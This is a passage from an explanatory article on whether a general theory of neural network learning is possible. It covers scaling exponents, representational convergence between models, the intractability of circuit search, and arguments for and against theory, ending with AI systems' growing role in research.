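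The learning rate may explain some of the conflicting results. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) studied a minimal model of a language model's output layer. Optimisers learned at different speeds per update, but their data exponents all approached 1/3 once the researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size for each amount of data. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) reported a compute exponent of 0.021 for very small transformers trained with AdamW and 0.005 for those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. Those runs used a constant learning rate, so the gap could partly reflect tuning.

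Architecture has a clearer effect outside language. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study of networks that predict the forces on atoms. On the same data and task, networks with the symmetries of space built in had different exponents from networks without them. For language models, Barkeshli and colleagues found a size exponent of about 0.5 with muP and 0.35 with standard settings. They call this result preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size. Simon and colleagues conclude that no framework can yet reliably predict exponents in realistic settings.

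### Do different models converge?

A general theory would be easier to find if networks trained in different ways learned much the same thing, and sometimes they do. Image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and others reported that as language models get better, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models, even though one kind is trained on text and the other on images. They suggested that networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, which they called "Platonic" after Plato's ideal forms.

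Two models may describe an item with lists of numbers of different lengths, so researchers usually compare which items each model treats as similar. The result depends on how they do this. Suppose two models place six words along a line:

| | cat | dog | car | truck | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so a measure based on nearest neighbours shows perfect agreement. But vehicles are closer to animals in one model and fruit is closer in the other, and the correlation between the two models' sets of 15 pairwise distances is only 0.37. Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gröger and others which found that the apparent convergence of real models depends crucially on the measure. Researchers have not agreed which measure to use.

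Some models also clearly do not converge, such as the networks that learned different methods for modular addition. Where models are similar, the cause may be their data. Biderman and colleagues note that training text is often at least 90% English, and that models trained in exactly the same way learn some languages more easily than others. Agreement between English-language models could therefore reflect similar text rather than a general law of learning. Similar text would not explain why language models resemble vision models, but shared content might, since captions and photographs represent many of the same things. Simon and colleagues themselves suspect that shared structure in data is the cause.

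### Reasons to doubt the project

Able researchers have worked on theories of neural networks for decades without finding a general one. Many of the cases they can solve leave out something essential, such as nonlinearity or realistic data, and these cases may not combine into a general theory. Simon and colleagues answer that large language models are recent, that many of the regularities worth explaining appeared only with them, and that other sciences also took decades. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, which shows that success is still possible, but engineers have also built many things that never got a compact theory. The work on exponents is better evidence because it has begun to produce numerical predictions that experiments can test.

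In 2024, Federico Adolfi and others proved that many versions of the search for a circuit are computationally intractable, even in simple feed-forward networks, and that accepting an approximate answer often does not help. A model with 300 attention heads has about 10^90 possible subsets of heads, and these results imply that no general method can avoid an infeasible search in every case. However, they concern the hardest cases, and trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi's team also found some narrower questions that a computer can answer efficiently. Learning mechanics avoids much of the problem because predicting an average loss does not require finding a circuit, but the results remain a serious obstacle to combining it with a complete account of what a model computes.

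Others doubt that a theory is needed, since trial and error produced today's models and developers can use a scaling law without knowing why it holds. Theory has saved some trial and error, as with muP. Still, the case for doing without it is strong if the only aim is a lower loss or a higher benchmark score, but weaker when something goes wrong. After Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, Google failed for years to correct the classifier and eventually stopped it from recognising primates at all. Biderman and colleagues compare this kind of repair to early aviation, when builders adjusted wings by trial and error until wind-tunnel measurements, and later aerodynamic theory, let them predict how a design would fly. Simon and colleagues add that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

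AI systems may work out the theory before people do. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. These figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models and cover research and development in general, not just theory. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to remain involved and think it unlikely that AI systems will suddenly solve the problem alone. The rapid rise in Claude's share makes that forecast less certain. Simon and colleagues also argue that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves, whoever discovers it. Otherwise they would have to rely on the systems' explanations of how they work, which can be wrong, as when Claude incorrectly described how it had added 36 and 59.
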